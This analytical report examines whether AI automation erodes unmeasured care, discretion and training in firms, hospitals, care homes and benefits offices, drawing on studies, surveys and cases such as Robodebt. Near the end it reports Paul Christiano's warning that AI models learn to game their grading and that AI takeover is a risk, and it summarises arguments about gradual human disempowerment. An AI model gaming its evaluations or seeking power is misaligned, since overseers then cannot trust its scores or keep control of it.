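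Some employees disagree. One told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that oversight was too weak for such a fast rollout. Both accounts could be true, because the models could make fewer errors than people did and still make many. An error rate also depends on who decides what counts as an error. If reviewers check only whether a decision followed the written policy, they will miss cases where a sensible moderator would have made an exception.

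At the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, staff worked faster, customers were as satisfied as before, and nobody had to apologise. These results would have had little news value, and the public knows about them only because economists obtained the data.

### Which losses become news

The troubled cases differ more than their headlines suggest.

| Company | What got worse | How outsiders learned of it | Was unmeasured work neglected? |
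|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Service quality, in the chief executive's judgement | He said so in an interview | Possibly, though the AI may not have been the cause |
| Commonwealth Bank | Capacity to answer calls | Staff and their union objected | No, the bank misjudged the number of calls |
| Ford | Reliability of cars | Recalls, warranty costs and executives' remarks | Partly, because the checks lacked engineers' experience |
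| Meta | Stability of its systems | Reuters obtained internal documents | Possibly, since agents did things that people would know to avoid |

Three of the four losses showed up in something the company could count. Losses that don't appear in a company's figures are hard for the company to report and for journalists to write about, so these cases don't show that automation mostly harms measured work. The fourth loss, Klarna's, is public only because the chief executive chose to talk about it.

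Suppose 100 companies automate their support desks. Sixty lose nothing of value, 25 lose something that no metric records, and 15 suffer a loss that shows up in costs or complaints. Newspapers report on five of those 15. Someone who reads those five stories might wrongly conclude that automation usually fails and that companies always notice when it does. The newspapers would have printed the same stories if 25 companies had lost nothing and 60 had suffered a hidden loss, so readers can't tell from them how common hidden losses are.

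Companies also choose when to admit a mistake. Ford's executives described their trouble with AI on a call on 24 June 2026, the day before J.D. Power's results ranked Ford first among mainstream brands. Admitting the trouble made the recovery more impressive. A carmaker that had the same trouble but hadn't recovered would have had little reason to hold such a call.

Reported successes are biased in a similar way. Klarna publicised its assistant's first-month results, when it could count chats and minutes but could not yet know whether customers would leave. Other companies may get good results from AI and not report them, perhaps to avoid helping competitors or alarming staff. Company cases can therefore show how a loss happens, as Ford's does quite clearly, but counting them is almost no help in estimating how often it happens.

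## What has happened to care and discretion in hospitals, care homes and public offices?

Hospitals and schools have been more open about their results than most companies, and researchers have tested AI there in randomised trials. These trials help show whether people use the time AI saves them to give better care.

### Where the saved time goes

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including teachers, office clerks and customer support staff. Among chatbot users, 85% said they put the time they saved into other job tasks. About 30% said they spent longer on the task the chatbot had sped up, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure, so some people evidently did more than one of these.

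Most people therefore keep working when AI saves them time. But "other job tasks" could mean care, such as sitting with a struggling pupil, or just answering more email.

Chatbots also freed up little time. In an earlier version of the study, users saved 2.8% of their time on average, or just over an hour in a 40-hour week, according to TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time*. Employers don't seem to have used that saving to cut jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official records and found that employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not change relative to other workplaces. Users' recorded hours did not change either. The records stop in December 2024, when firms used far fewer AI agents than they do now, so they provide little evidence about what happens when software takes over a whole task.

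Some of the saved time goes on work that AI has created. About 17% of users whose employers promoted chatbots had new tasks because of them, and 35% of new AI-related tasks involved checking the output or making sure AI use complied with rules. Teachers, for example, now check whether pupils used a chatbot to write their homework. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot at work still had extra work because of chatbots.

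A randomised trial in England measured teachers' time more carefully. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that tests teaching methods, published the trial of 259 science teachers at 68 schools in 2024. Teachers who used ChatGPT with a short guide spent 56 minutes a week planning lessons, about a third less than the 82 minutes spent by those who planned without AI. Experts who did not know which teachers had used ChatGPT saw no difference in the quality of a sample of lesson materials. It is harder to say whether pupils gained anything from the time saved, since lesson materials don't show how patiently a teacher explained them.

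### AI that writes doctors' notes

American doctors spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note for the doctor to correct. Hospitals need these notes for billing, and their record systems log how long each one takes, but not whether the doctor looked up from the keyboard when the patient began to cry.

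In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a two-month trial in Los Angeles, researchers randomly assigned 238 doctors to use one of two AI scribes or none. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than doctors without a scribe. Those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot saved too little time for the trial to detect. The savings were 23 seconds a note with Nabla and 5 with DAX Copilot, according to EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study*. A doctor who sees 25 patients a week would save less than ten minutes a week with Nabla. The average savings were low partly because doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits.

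*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of research on these tools, describes a Wisconsin trial in which 66 practitioners received a scribe in random order over 24 weeks. They spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on documentation, and their scores for exhaustion and disengagement improved. The disengagement scores are relevant here because the questions typically ask whether clinicians have become less empathetic towards their patients. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the AI company paid for none of the research.

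The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026), compared 1,809 clinicians who had received a scribe with 6,772 who had not, at five American academic health systems. It was not randomised, and at four of the five systems clinicians could choose whether to have a scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, having a scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation and 13 fewer minutes in the record system overall. Clinicians with a scribe also saw about half a patient more a week. Their work in the record system outside office hours did not change significantly.

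These figures give a rough account of where the time went for a doctor with three eight-hour clinic days a week and half-hour appointments. The doctor saves 48 minutes a week on notes but only 40 in the record system overall, so about 8 minutes have gone on other work there. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that this could be answering patients' messages or dealing with test results. Half an extra appointment takes another 15 minutes. The study did not track the remaining 25 minutes, which could have gone to patients, colleagues or lunch.

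Employers can easily fill that time with more patients. None of the five health systems made clinicians book more patients in exchange for a scribe, but visits still rose a little. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, which also compared doctors with and without the tool, found that those with it had 0.8 more visits a week and billed slightly more for each visit. A hospital that wanted to recover the cost of thousands of licences might well set a higher target for visits.

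### Fewer minutes or more attention?

AI scribes seem to improve doctors' feelings about their work by more than the few minutes saved each day would explain. In the Los Angeles trial, doctors with either scribe did better on a burnout questionnaire than those without, although one of the scribes, DAX Copilot, saved almost no time. The doctors knew they had a scribe and may simply have been glad of it. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* surveyed clinicians before they got a scribe and again after 30 days of use. The share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. Clinicians also reported giving patients more attention, and were more inclined to agree that they could fit in an extra urgent patient. Fitting in an urgent patient is a good example of discretion, and it requires some spare time in the day. But the study had no comparison group,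 and after only a month the scribe's novelty may have affected the answers.

Rebecca Mishuris, who worked on the five-site study, said in a release from Mass General Brigham, a participating hospital group, that the modest time savings probably couldn't fully account for changes in burnout. One plausible explanation is that the scribe helps mainly during the appointment, when the doctor can listen without typing. If so, most of the gain in care would not show up in a record of minutes saved.

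Doctors' own estimates of the time they save are less reliable than system logs. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most users thought the tool saved them hours of after-hours work a week. The record system showed that even the heaviest users spent only 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes. Burnout did not change significantly. People who misjudge their time this badly may also misjudge how much attention they give. Nobody in these studies observed visits directly, and the outcomes come from system logs, bills and questionnaires that the clinicians filled in. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, rates the evidence on time savings as low-certainty and notes that two companies' products dominate the research.

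The extra attention may also go mostly to the patients who are easiest to treat. The emergency medicine review describes one department where doctors used a scribe in 11% of eligible cases, mainly for less serious conditions and for patients who didn't need an interpreter.

Junior doctors also learn from writing notes, because they have to decide what mattered in a case to write it up. In Rotenstein and colleagues' study, the 37 trainee doctors with scribes cut their documentation time by more than an hour and a half for every eight hours of appointments, far more than their seniors did. The group is too small to tell us much about trainees in general. The log records the time saved, but not whether the trainees learned less as a result.

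On present evidence, scribes have not made doctors' care worse and have probably made it slightly better. Doctors were still responsible for the note and had to read it. They reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant errors.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Most of what a good nursing home does is not measured. Japan has subsidised robots for nursing homes since 2015, mainly because the homes can't find enough staff. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) studied 857 homes in 2017, when 26% used at least one robot. The most common kind monitored residents and alerted staff when somebody fell or got out of bed. Others helped staff lift people or helped residents walk.

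Homes with robots had between 3% and 8% more staff than homes without. That comparison could mislead, because well-run homes may be more likely both to buy robots and to keep their workers. Eggleston and colleagues therefore relied on differences in how many robots regional governments planned to subsidise, which seem to have had little to do with local staffing. They estimated that robots increased the number of care workers by 28% and the number of nurses by 39%. Managers were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

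The increase came entirely from people on flexible contracts, often part-time and with fewer benefits. The survey did not record hours, so residents may not have received 28% more care. If a home replaces two full-time carers with four part-timers, it has more staff, but each carer spends less time with residents.

Japanese homes also had unusually little reason to cut staff. Those in the study were all non-profit and nearly full, and the government fixed their prices, so they couldn't earn much by looking after more residents with the same staff. Carers were so scarce that few managers would have wanted to lose one. A company with a support desk and a target for its wage bill has much more reason to cut staff.

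A later study of Japanese homes, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), surveyed homes in 2020 and 2022 about which tasks people did and which ones robots did. As robots took on more, care workers moved their effort towards what the study calls "human touch" tasks. Homes that adopted robots also used restraints less and had fewer cases of bed sores. Restraint use is a useful measure because a home without enough staff to watch everyone may tie people down to stop them falling. According to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the link was strongest for monitoring robots. Robots that helped residents move about were associated with more falls.

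This is the closest thing to direct evidence that automation can move people's effort into care, but it relies on care homes that chose to buy robots and on what they reported about their own work.

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home with 80 residents and 37 care staff. The home tried a lifting robot called Hug, a robotic seal called Paro and a humanoid robot called Pepper. Together they gave the staff more work, because somebody had to move, clean, store and update them. Wright told Danely, in an interview in *Relatives and Robots*, that this work displaced the skilled part of the job, which was talking to residents and building relationships with them, and put more distance between residents and carers.

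The care workers rejected Hug, a machine that lifts people, even though more than 80% of them had back pain. They wanted to care with their own hands, and one said that the robot moved residents "like a piece of luggage". For these workers, lifting a frail person out of bed was also a time to hold them and ask how the night had been. An engineer would probably describe it as a physical task with a clear result, which makes it look easy to automate.

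The two bodies of research conflict less than they seem to. Monitoring robots had the best results in the surveys, and none of the three robots Wright watched was of that kind. Watching a bed at night is fairly easy to separate from the rest of care, unlike lifting and conversation. The staff in the care home Wright studied also didn't dislike machines in general. They kept their records on tablets and were happy to have robotic vacuum cleaners.

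The studies also differ in whom they asked. In a 2020 survey by Eggleston and colleagues, 88% of managers agreed that lifting robots that stand apart from the carer, as Hug does, reduce the physical burden on staff. That may be true of robots that staff are willing to use. Wright heard from several homes that people had largely stopped using their robots within a few months, so a survey of which homes own robots could count some that are no longer used.

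### Twelve nurses at Montefiore

People can disagree about whether a job involves any care or judgement. On 28 May 2026 Montefiore, a hospital group in the Bronx, New York, told 12 nurses that it was eliminating their positions. They worked in utilisation review, reading patients' records and showing insurers that treatment was medically necessary so that the insurers would pay for it.

The nurses' union NYSNA says that Montefiore is replacing nurses with AI. In *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), it argues that the work depends on years of bedside experience, without which insurers may never approve treatment for complicated cases. Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for 39 years, wanted a licensed nurse to keep doing the final review, with AI as support. She told reporters that most of her cases "don't fit a template" (Bronx Times, *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off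 to be replaced by AI*, 2026).

Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading". A spokesperson described the new software as a "nonclinical program" that helps with paperwork. Another of the nurses, Ajita Mathew, said management had told them the product, from a company called Datavant, was not AI. The Real News Network points out that Datavant's website describes it as an AI platform. The nurses could not find out whether a nurse or a machine would select the relevant parts of a patient's record and send them to the insurer. Shuler and her colleagues had started using the tool after a strike that winter and thought it was meant to clear the backlog.

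The disagreement is over what the 12 nurses did. If they mainly sent documents, the hospital has automated a clerical task and lost little. If they noticed when a record understated how ill a patient was, and argued the point, the hospital has lost an advocate for its most complicated patients. The job could have involved both on different days.

Montefiore has a good reason to find out which is right, because it loses money when an insurer refuses to pay. A rise in refusals would show up in its accounts, but harm to patients would be harder to see, such as an extra month's wait for an operation that the insurer eventually approved. The dispute is a warning, but it is not yet evidence that any patient lost care.

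### Officials who can bend a rule

Discretion matters most to people who can't go elsewhere, such as those who depend on a benefits office. Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that police officers, teachers and welfare workers make public policy as well as carry it out, because their decisions determine how the people they deal with experience it. They have too many cases and rules that never quite fit, so they constantly decide whom to believe, whom to help first and when to overlook a violation.

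In 2002 two Dutch scholars, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, described how computers were changing the discretion of public officials. At first an official judged each case. Later the official typed answers into a program that largely determined the result. In the final stage, which they saw in Dutch student grants and traffic fines, software handled ordinary cases from start to finish, and people dealt mainly with complaints and questions. They argued that discretion had moved to the people who designed the system, who had to decide in advance, for everybody, what counted as income or as living at home.

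A designer has time to think and can treat everyone alike, but never meets the claimants and so can't notice when a rule produces an absurd result for one of them.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran in its main form from 2016 to 2019, is the best-documented example of what can go wrong. It was meant to recover overpaid benefits. The benefits office compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the tax office's annual figure.

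Officials used to investigate such mismatches and could ask an employer for pay records before deciding that anyone owed money. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. Robodebt sent up to 20,000 notices a week by leaving out most of the investigation. People had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they couldn't, the software divided their annual income equally among the 26 fortnights of the year and treated the average as their actual earnings for each fortnight.

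Suppose someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, went on benefits and truthfully reported no income from then on.

| | First 13 fortnights (in work) | Last 13 fortnights (on benefits) |
|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | $1,000 | $0 |
| Income reported to the benefits office | None required | $0 |
| Income the software assumed | $500 | $500 |

If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the software would calculate a debt of 13 × $250 = $3,250, even though the person owes nothing. An official with the payslips would quickly have seen this.

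The government counted mismatches and the money it expected to recover, and wrote the savings into its budget, but it stopped having officials judge whether a mismatch meant anything. In 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful. In 2021 the court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay the scheme's victims a further A$475 million.

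Software was only part of the cause. Officials could average incomes without it, and had sometimes done so before. The commission placed much of the blame on ministers and senior officials, who went ahead although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method had no legal basis. Automation let them apply a bad rule hundreds of thousands of times without anyone having to look at a case and feel uneasy.

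### Care hours in Arkansas

In 2016 the US state of Arkansas changed how it allocated help at home to disabled people. Until then, nurses had assessed each person and used their judgement to set the weekly hours. Nurses still visited and completed a long questionnaire, but an algorithm now used some of the answers to put each person into a group, which determined the hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help getting out of bed and eating, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Her nurse could see her situation but could not change her hours.

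Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state. The case revealed several faults, The Verge reported in 2018, including an error in how the software handled cerebral palsy. That year a judge struck the system down because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. The ruling did not establish that the nurses had allocated hours better, and some people had gained hours under the algorithm.

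In both cases the automated system dealt with something easy to record, such as annual income or answers on a form, and people lost the authority to say that the record had missed something.

### The case against discretion

Arkansas had a serious argument for its algorithm. Nurses who rely on judgement will give different amounts of care to people with similar needs, and a patient shouldn't get less help because their nurse happened to be strict.

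Discretion can be discriminatory as well as inconsistent, and some people subject to it would probably prefer a rule. Sanford Schram and co-authors gave welfare case managers in Florida descriptions of invented clients and asked whether they would cut off each client's benefits for breaking a rule. When the description included something discrediting about the client's past, the managers were more likely to recommend the penalty if the client was Black than if the client was white. American asylum decisions depend heavily on who decides the case. A study published in 2007 found that Colombians applying in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building.

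People harmed by a fixed rule can also challenge the rule itself. Once the Australian government had conceded that averaging was unlawful in one woman's case, its claims against hundreds of thousands of others collapsed. But when a thousand officials are each a little harsher towards people they dislike, there is no single decision that a court could overturn. Lipsky described how overworked officials favour the clients who are easiest to help.

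The argument supports consistent rules, but it doesn't justify removing the person who can spot an exception. A benefits office can let software propose a result but require officials to explain in writing when they depart from it. These explanations make inconsistent treatment visible, and someone like Dobbs still has a person to persuade. However, the office has to pay for the officials' time, and Robodebt was expected to save money largely by avoiding that expense.

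### Newer systems in benefits offices

Robodebt and the Arkansas algorithm followed rules that people had written. Newer systems learn from past cases or read ordinary text, so they could in principle take in details that a fixed formula leaves out.

Amsterdam tried hard to build such a system well. Its Smart Check model looked for welfare applications that deserved closer investigation, and the city consulted experts and adjusted the model to treat groups of applicants equally. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported in 2025 that when the city tried the model on real applications, it was biased again, this time against different groups, and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Unlike Australia, Amsterdam had compared the software with its own staff before relying on it, and it abandoned the model.

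AI can also detect some signs that a person needs help. In January 2025 the Guardian reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which receives about 25,000 letters a day, was using AI to read them and pick out people in urgent need. Letters had previously waited weeks for someone to read them. A claimant who mentions that the heating is off and the baby is ill may now get a call sooner, provided the department still employs someone with the time and authority to make it. The software will not prioritise a claimant who is too proud to mention such problems.

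## Does the loss spread through an organisation, and do firms notice it?

The last step of the claim is that neglect spreads beyond the automated task and nobody corrects it. Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people, but the harm came from one rule in one system. To become general, neglect would need a way to spread from the work a firm has automated to the work it hasn't. It could do so through budgets, promotions, the training of junior staff or informal help between colleagues, though only training has much recent data.

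### Budgets and promotions

Automation gives a department figures to show. Once AI agents close the support desk's tickets, the desk's manager can report a cost per ticket and ask for money to lower it further. The person who trains new staff has no such figure. If the finance director divides the budget according to proven returns, training will lose funding without anyone deciding that it matters less.

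In a survey by Knowledge at Wharton (2025), 72% of firms formally measured their gains from generative AI, mainly in productivity and profit. But firms may not spend most where returns are highest. Fortune (2025) reported that more than half of generative AI budgets went to sales and marketing, although MIT researchers had found the biggest returns in back-office work. One explanation is that executives find sales figures easier to present to a board.

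This evidence is thin. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), the study behind Fortune's article, relied on interviews with 52 organisations and answers from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. According to Serokell's *Beyond the Hype*, the leaders were dividing up a hypothetical budget. The study also looked at how firms divide their AI spending, not at whether they took money from training or customer care, so the idea that the loss spreads through budgets remains a conjecture.

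The evidence on promotion is better but older. Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue studied sales staff at 131 firms and found that firms tended to promote their best sellers, even though other characteristics better predicted who would manage well. People promoted for their numbers may then judge others the same way. Nobody seems to have tested whether automation strengthens this habit. It could weaken it, because support staff can't earn promotion by closing tickets if software closes them all.

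### Juniors who no longer do the routine work

In many professions, trainees do dull work for less than it is worth in exchange for training. A junior lawyer checks documents for a partner, who profits from the difference and teaches the junior in return. The junior has no money to pay for training in advance and can't make a binding promise to pay later. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) ask what happens to this exchange when AI does the dull work almost for free. Rayo told Kellogg Insight, for *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), that apprentices are losing what they trade for knowledge.

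AI also makes fully trained people more productive, which gives trainees more to learn and makes advanced trainees more valuable to the firm. In the model, the balance depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If this ratio is above e (about 2.718), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI.

Suppose a novice produces $100,000 a year and a trained lawyer $300,000. The ratio is 3, which is high enough to guarantee that training continues. If better AI raises the novice's output to $150,000 and the lawyer's to $360,000, both produce more, but the ratio falls to 2.4, which is too low for that guarantee. The partner has less knowledge to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances could end the career path.

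Expertise can decline even if every junior keeps a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models novices as learning beside an expert and becoming exactly as skilled as that expert. If the best expert, with a skill of 10, employs four novices, the next generation has four experts with a skill of 10. If automation lets that expert manage with two novices, the other two go to work for someone with a skill of 6. Output rises at once, because machines do the routine tasks better and a second expert now employs novices. But the next generation's average skill is only 8, and its less skilled half will also train novices.

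The novices who lost their places would pay for them out of future earnings, but they can't, because no lender accepts tacit knowledge as security and wages can't go below zero. Ide also describes how automation could make good practice spread faster than before. If it saves so much supervision that the best expert can run three projects instead of one, that expert will need six novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI looks more like the first case, in which novices lose their places.

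That evidence consists mainly of employment figures. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the least exposed. Employment in the most exposed occupations therefore fell 19% relative to the least exposed (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

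Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment of young workers fell in jobs that depend on written, teachable knowledge, and employment of experienced workers rose in jobs that depend on tacit knowledge. If AI explains this, employers value what people learn through practice but are hiring fewer young people who could learn it.

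AI may not explain the employment gap for young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the patterns descriptive in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was in wide use.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar decline in public data. Young people's employment in exposed industries recently fell by about 16% relative to older workers and other industries. The same calculation gives falls of about 15% and 18% after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before chatbots. Exposed industries shed older workers too after those recessions, whereas this time older workers' employment seems to have held up. In a second source of public data, the recent decline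 was about 12% by one method and only 2% by another.

Data on job advertisements conflict. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that American entry-level postings were 7.5% lower in May 2026 than a year before, while senior postings were 14.7% higher. But *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites work by Iscenko and Millet in which junior and senior postings in occupations exposed to AI had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. Studies of individual employers have also had mixed results. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found slower junior hiring at firms that adopted AI, Humlum and Vestergaard found no such effect in Denmark, and a third study linked adoption of an AI coding tool to more hiring of entry-level programmers.

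There are good data on young people's jobs but almost none on what they learn. A firm that hires fewer juniors may train them better, and the support staff whom Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied seem to have learned from their AI tool. Any shortage of experts would appear only in perhaps ten years, when the juniors not hired now would have become experts.

### Help and warnings between colleagues

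Critics describe the last channel most vividly but measure it least. In *What You Lose in the Tunnel*, Brown (2026) argues that firms can't automate the routine 90% of a job and keep people for the hard 10%, for the same reason that automating tickets can cut off warnings to the engineers. Brown, a technology consultant, bases this on experience.

The people who plan job cuts may have no record of the work that is hard to measure. In *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (Canadian HR Reporter, 2026), management professor Nita Chhinzer says that job descriptions still list only required tasks. She estimates that about half of job performance falls outside those tasks, in things like spotting problems and taking initiative. Performance reviews don't supply the missing information, because managers often inflate them to protect their staff or to look good themselves.

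It is plausible that informal help declines across a firm, but so far this is a conjecture. Ju and Aral's finding on social messages in teams with an AI partner gives it some support, as does the Australian finding on help between co-workers. Neither study counted warnings or followed an organisation after it automated a task.

### How a hidden loss becomes visible

Even a loss that spreads may not last, because people who stop benefiting from unmeasured work often react in ways a firm can count. Neglected customers leave, and revenue falls. Overloaded staff complain or resign, as at Commonwealth Bank. Poor designs lead to repairs under warranty. After Ford brought in its veteran engineers, its chief executive said the effect on warranty and recall costs was worth "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026).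 If customers could not have avoided a loss by leaving, a court case can still put a price on it.

These signals rarely show what caused them, so a firm that loses customers may blame its prices. They also arrive late, and the delay matters. For example, a firm might have 100 customers, each worth $10 of profit a month. Cutting unmeasured work would raise the profit per customer to $12, but some customers would leave once they noticed the difference.

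| What happens | Profit over two years | Profit over five years |
|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps the unmeasured work | $24,000 | $60,000 |
| It cuts the work, and 30 customers leave after 6 months | $22,320 | $52,560 |
| It cuts the work, and 30 customers leave after 12 months | $24,480 | $54,720 |
| It cuts the work, and 10 customers leave after 12 months | $27,360 | $66,240 |

If customers notice within six months, the cut fails quickly and a sensible manager reverses it. If they take a year to notice, a manager judged on two years of results gains from the cut, even though the owners lose over five years.

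The last row represents weak competition. Only ten customers have a better alternative, so the cut stays profitable indefinitely. The firm may notice the loss and still have no reason to correct it. The same is true when the harm falls on people who were never customers, and most of all when those affected have no choice of provider, as in a benefits office. In that case, correction has to come from courts, elections or staff who refuse to comply.

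### Rehiring after AI layoffs

Rehiring is the most visible sign that firms have noticed a problem. In 2026, three companies surveyed employers or workers about it: Careerminds (*AI-led layoffs*, 2026), the recruitment firm Robert Half, and SHL, which calls the practice "AI rebounding".

| Survey | Who answered | Main result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careerminds, February | 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs in the past year | After AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had rehired for 25–50% of the roles, and 35.6% for more than half | Help for dismissed workers, and workforce planning |
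| Robert Half, July | US hiring managers whose organisations had cut positions because of AI | 32% had later restored the same or similar roles | Recruitment |
| SHL, June and July | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK | 19% of Americans and 13% of Britons said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back | Tests of employees' abilities |

Each sponsor sells something that a firm would want if it regretted its layoffs. The results also conflict. Combining two of Careerminds' groups, 68% of employers rehired for at least a quarter of the roles, more than twice the share that Robert Half found had restored any. Careerminds also overstates its own results. It claims in its summary heading that 75% of organisations spent more on AI redundancies than they saved, but it found that 30.9% lost money, 42.4% broke even and 26.7% came out ahead.

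SHL published its survey on 29 October 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), the research firm Propeller Insights questioned 1,029 people in the United States and 1,007 in Britain online. The 19% is a share of all the employed Americans who answered. Hong's Fortune article *AI rebounding* (2026) reports this correctly, but its headline misdescribes the figure as nearly a fifth of the workers whom AI had replaced.

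Taken literally, the figure is hard to believe. The United States has more than 150 million employed people, and 19% of them is over 28 million. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 121,401 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first ten months of 2026, and 54,836 in 2025. That count leaves out cuts that employers didn't announce or didn't attribute to AI, but it would have to miss more than 99% of all AI job cuts to fit SHL's result. Some respondents may have meant that AI took over part of their job, or ticked "yes" without much thought. SHL also asked about invitations to return, so its survey does not show how many people went back.

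Company records suggest that far fewer people return. Digital Watch's *Companies call back workers as AI fails to replace jobs* reports that Visier, a workforce analytics company, looked at 2.4 million employees of 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of laid-off workers had been rehired. The figure is not directly comparable because it counts individuals, and a firm can restore a role but give it to someone new.

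The reasons employers give are more useful than the totals. Among the managers in Robert Half's survey who had restored roles, 40% said the work needed institutional knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace, and 39% mentioned managing relationships. Both reasons are close to unmeasured work. But 39% cited higher demand, and a firm that rehires because business is good wasn't necessarily wrong to cut the roles. Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* reports similar figures, in which a third of employers said the remaining staff were burning out or overloaded.

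A firm that restores a role because it lost something valuable was wrong to cut it, which supports the claim that firms overlook unmeasured work. But the firm also noticed the loss and acted, which counts against the claim that the loss goes uncorrected. If 100 firms cut positions because of AI and behaved like those in Robert Half's survey, about 32 would restore some of the positions, including about 13 that did so because they missed people's knowledge. The other 68 would have lost nothing important, accepted the loss or not noticed it, and a survey about rehiring can't distinguish between these cases.

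Firms may also only partly correct the loss. Forrester predicts in *Predictions 2026* that firms will reverse half of the layoffs they attribute to AI, but that the jobs will return offshore or at lower wages. A new hire in another country may be able to answer calls but not know which engineer to warn. Tilo (2026) reports in *AI rebounding will cost more* that Gartner, another research firm, expects employers by 2029 to rehire 30% of the employees AI replaced. Both figures are predictions from firms that sell advice on the subject.

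Rehiring also works only while the skills exist somewhere. Brown compares AI with the outsourcing of computer departments, where companies could later buy their expertise back because the contractor's staff had kept doing the work. If software does the work everywhere, no other firm's staff are learning it. A firm that waits ten years to reverse course might face this problem, but not one that does so within six months, as about half of those in Careerminds' survey did.

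### From one firm to a whole society

Some AI researchers fear that the same loss could happen to society as a whole. In a 2019 essay, *What Failure Looks Like*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, argued that trial and error works well for goals that give quick, measurable feedback. AI will therefore make people much better at reaching those goals, while they improve only slowly at goals that require judgement. For example, they would get better at persuading someone faster than at helping them find out what is true, and at reducing reported crime faster than at preventing crime.

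At first people notice the difference and improve the measures. Later the systems become too complicated for them to see what has gone wrong, and those who benefit from the existing measures resist change. Society keeps hitting its targets while people gradually lose the ability to steer it, which can happen without any single disaster.

Christiano gave a more urgent version of the argument at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, according to Forbes Australia. He warned that training rewards AI models for high scores rather than for helping people, that models are learning to game the grading, and that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The danger he described in the lecture comes mainly from the models themselves, whereas the 2019 essay's discussion of measurement is mostly about institutions.

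Jan Kulveit and colleagues added a different mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes, for example, has to keep them reasonably prosperous. If AI supplies the labour, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if no AI system ever seeks power. The usual remedies, such as strikes, also weaken, because an organisation that doesn't need its staff has less to fear if they stop work.

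Catalini and colleagues call their economic version the "Hollow Economy", in which recorded output grows explosively while its real usefulness declines. Experts speed this up by turning their knowledge into training data for the systems that will replace them. Each expert gains by selling what they know, but together they reduce the expertise that people would need to check the results.

Economists' standard reply is that customers can enforce quality that no contract specifies, provided they eventually find out what they bought. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler made this argument in 1981. Customers pay a little more than the product costs to make, and a firm that lets quality slip loses that extra profit on all its future sales. Even if nobody measures warmth on the telephone, customers only have to know after a few calls which company they would rather deal with. If most firms become careless,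 a careful one can charge more.

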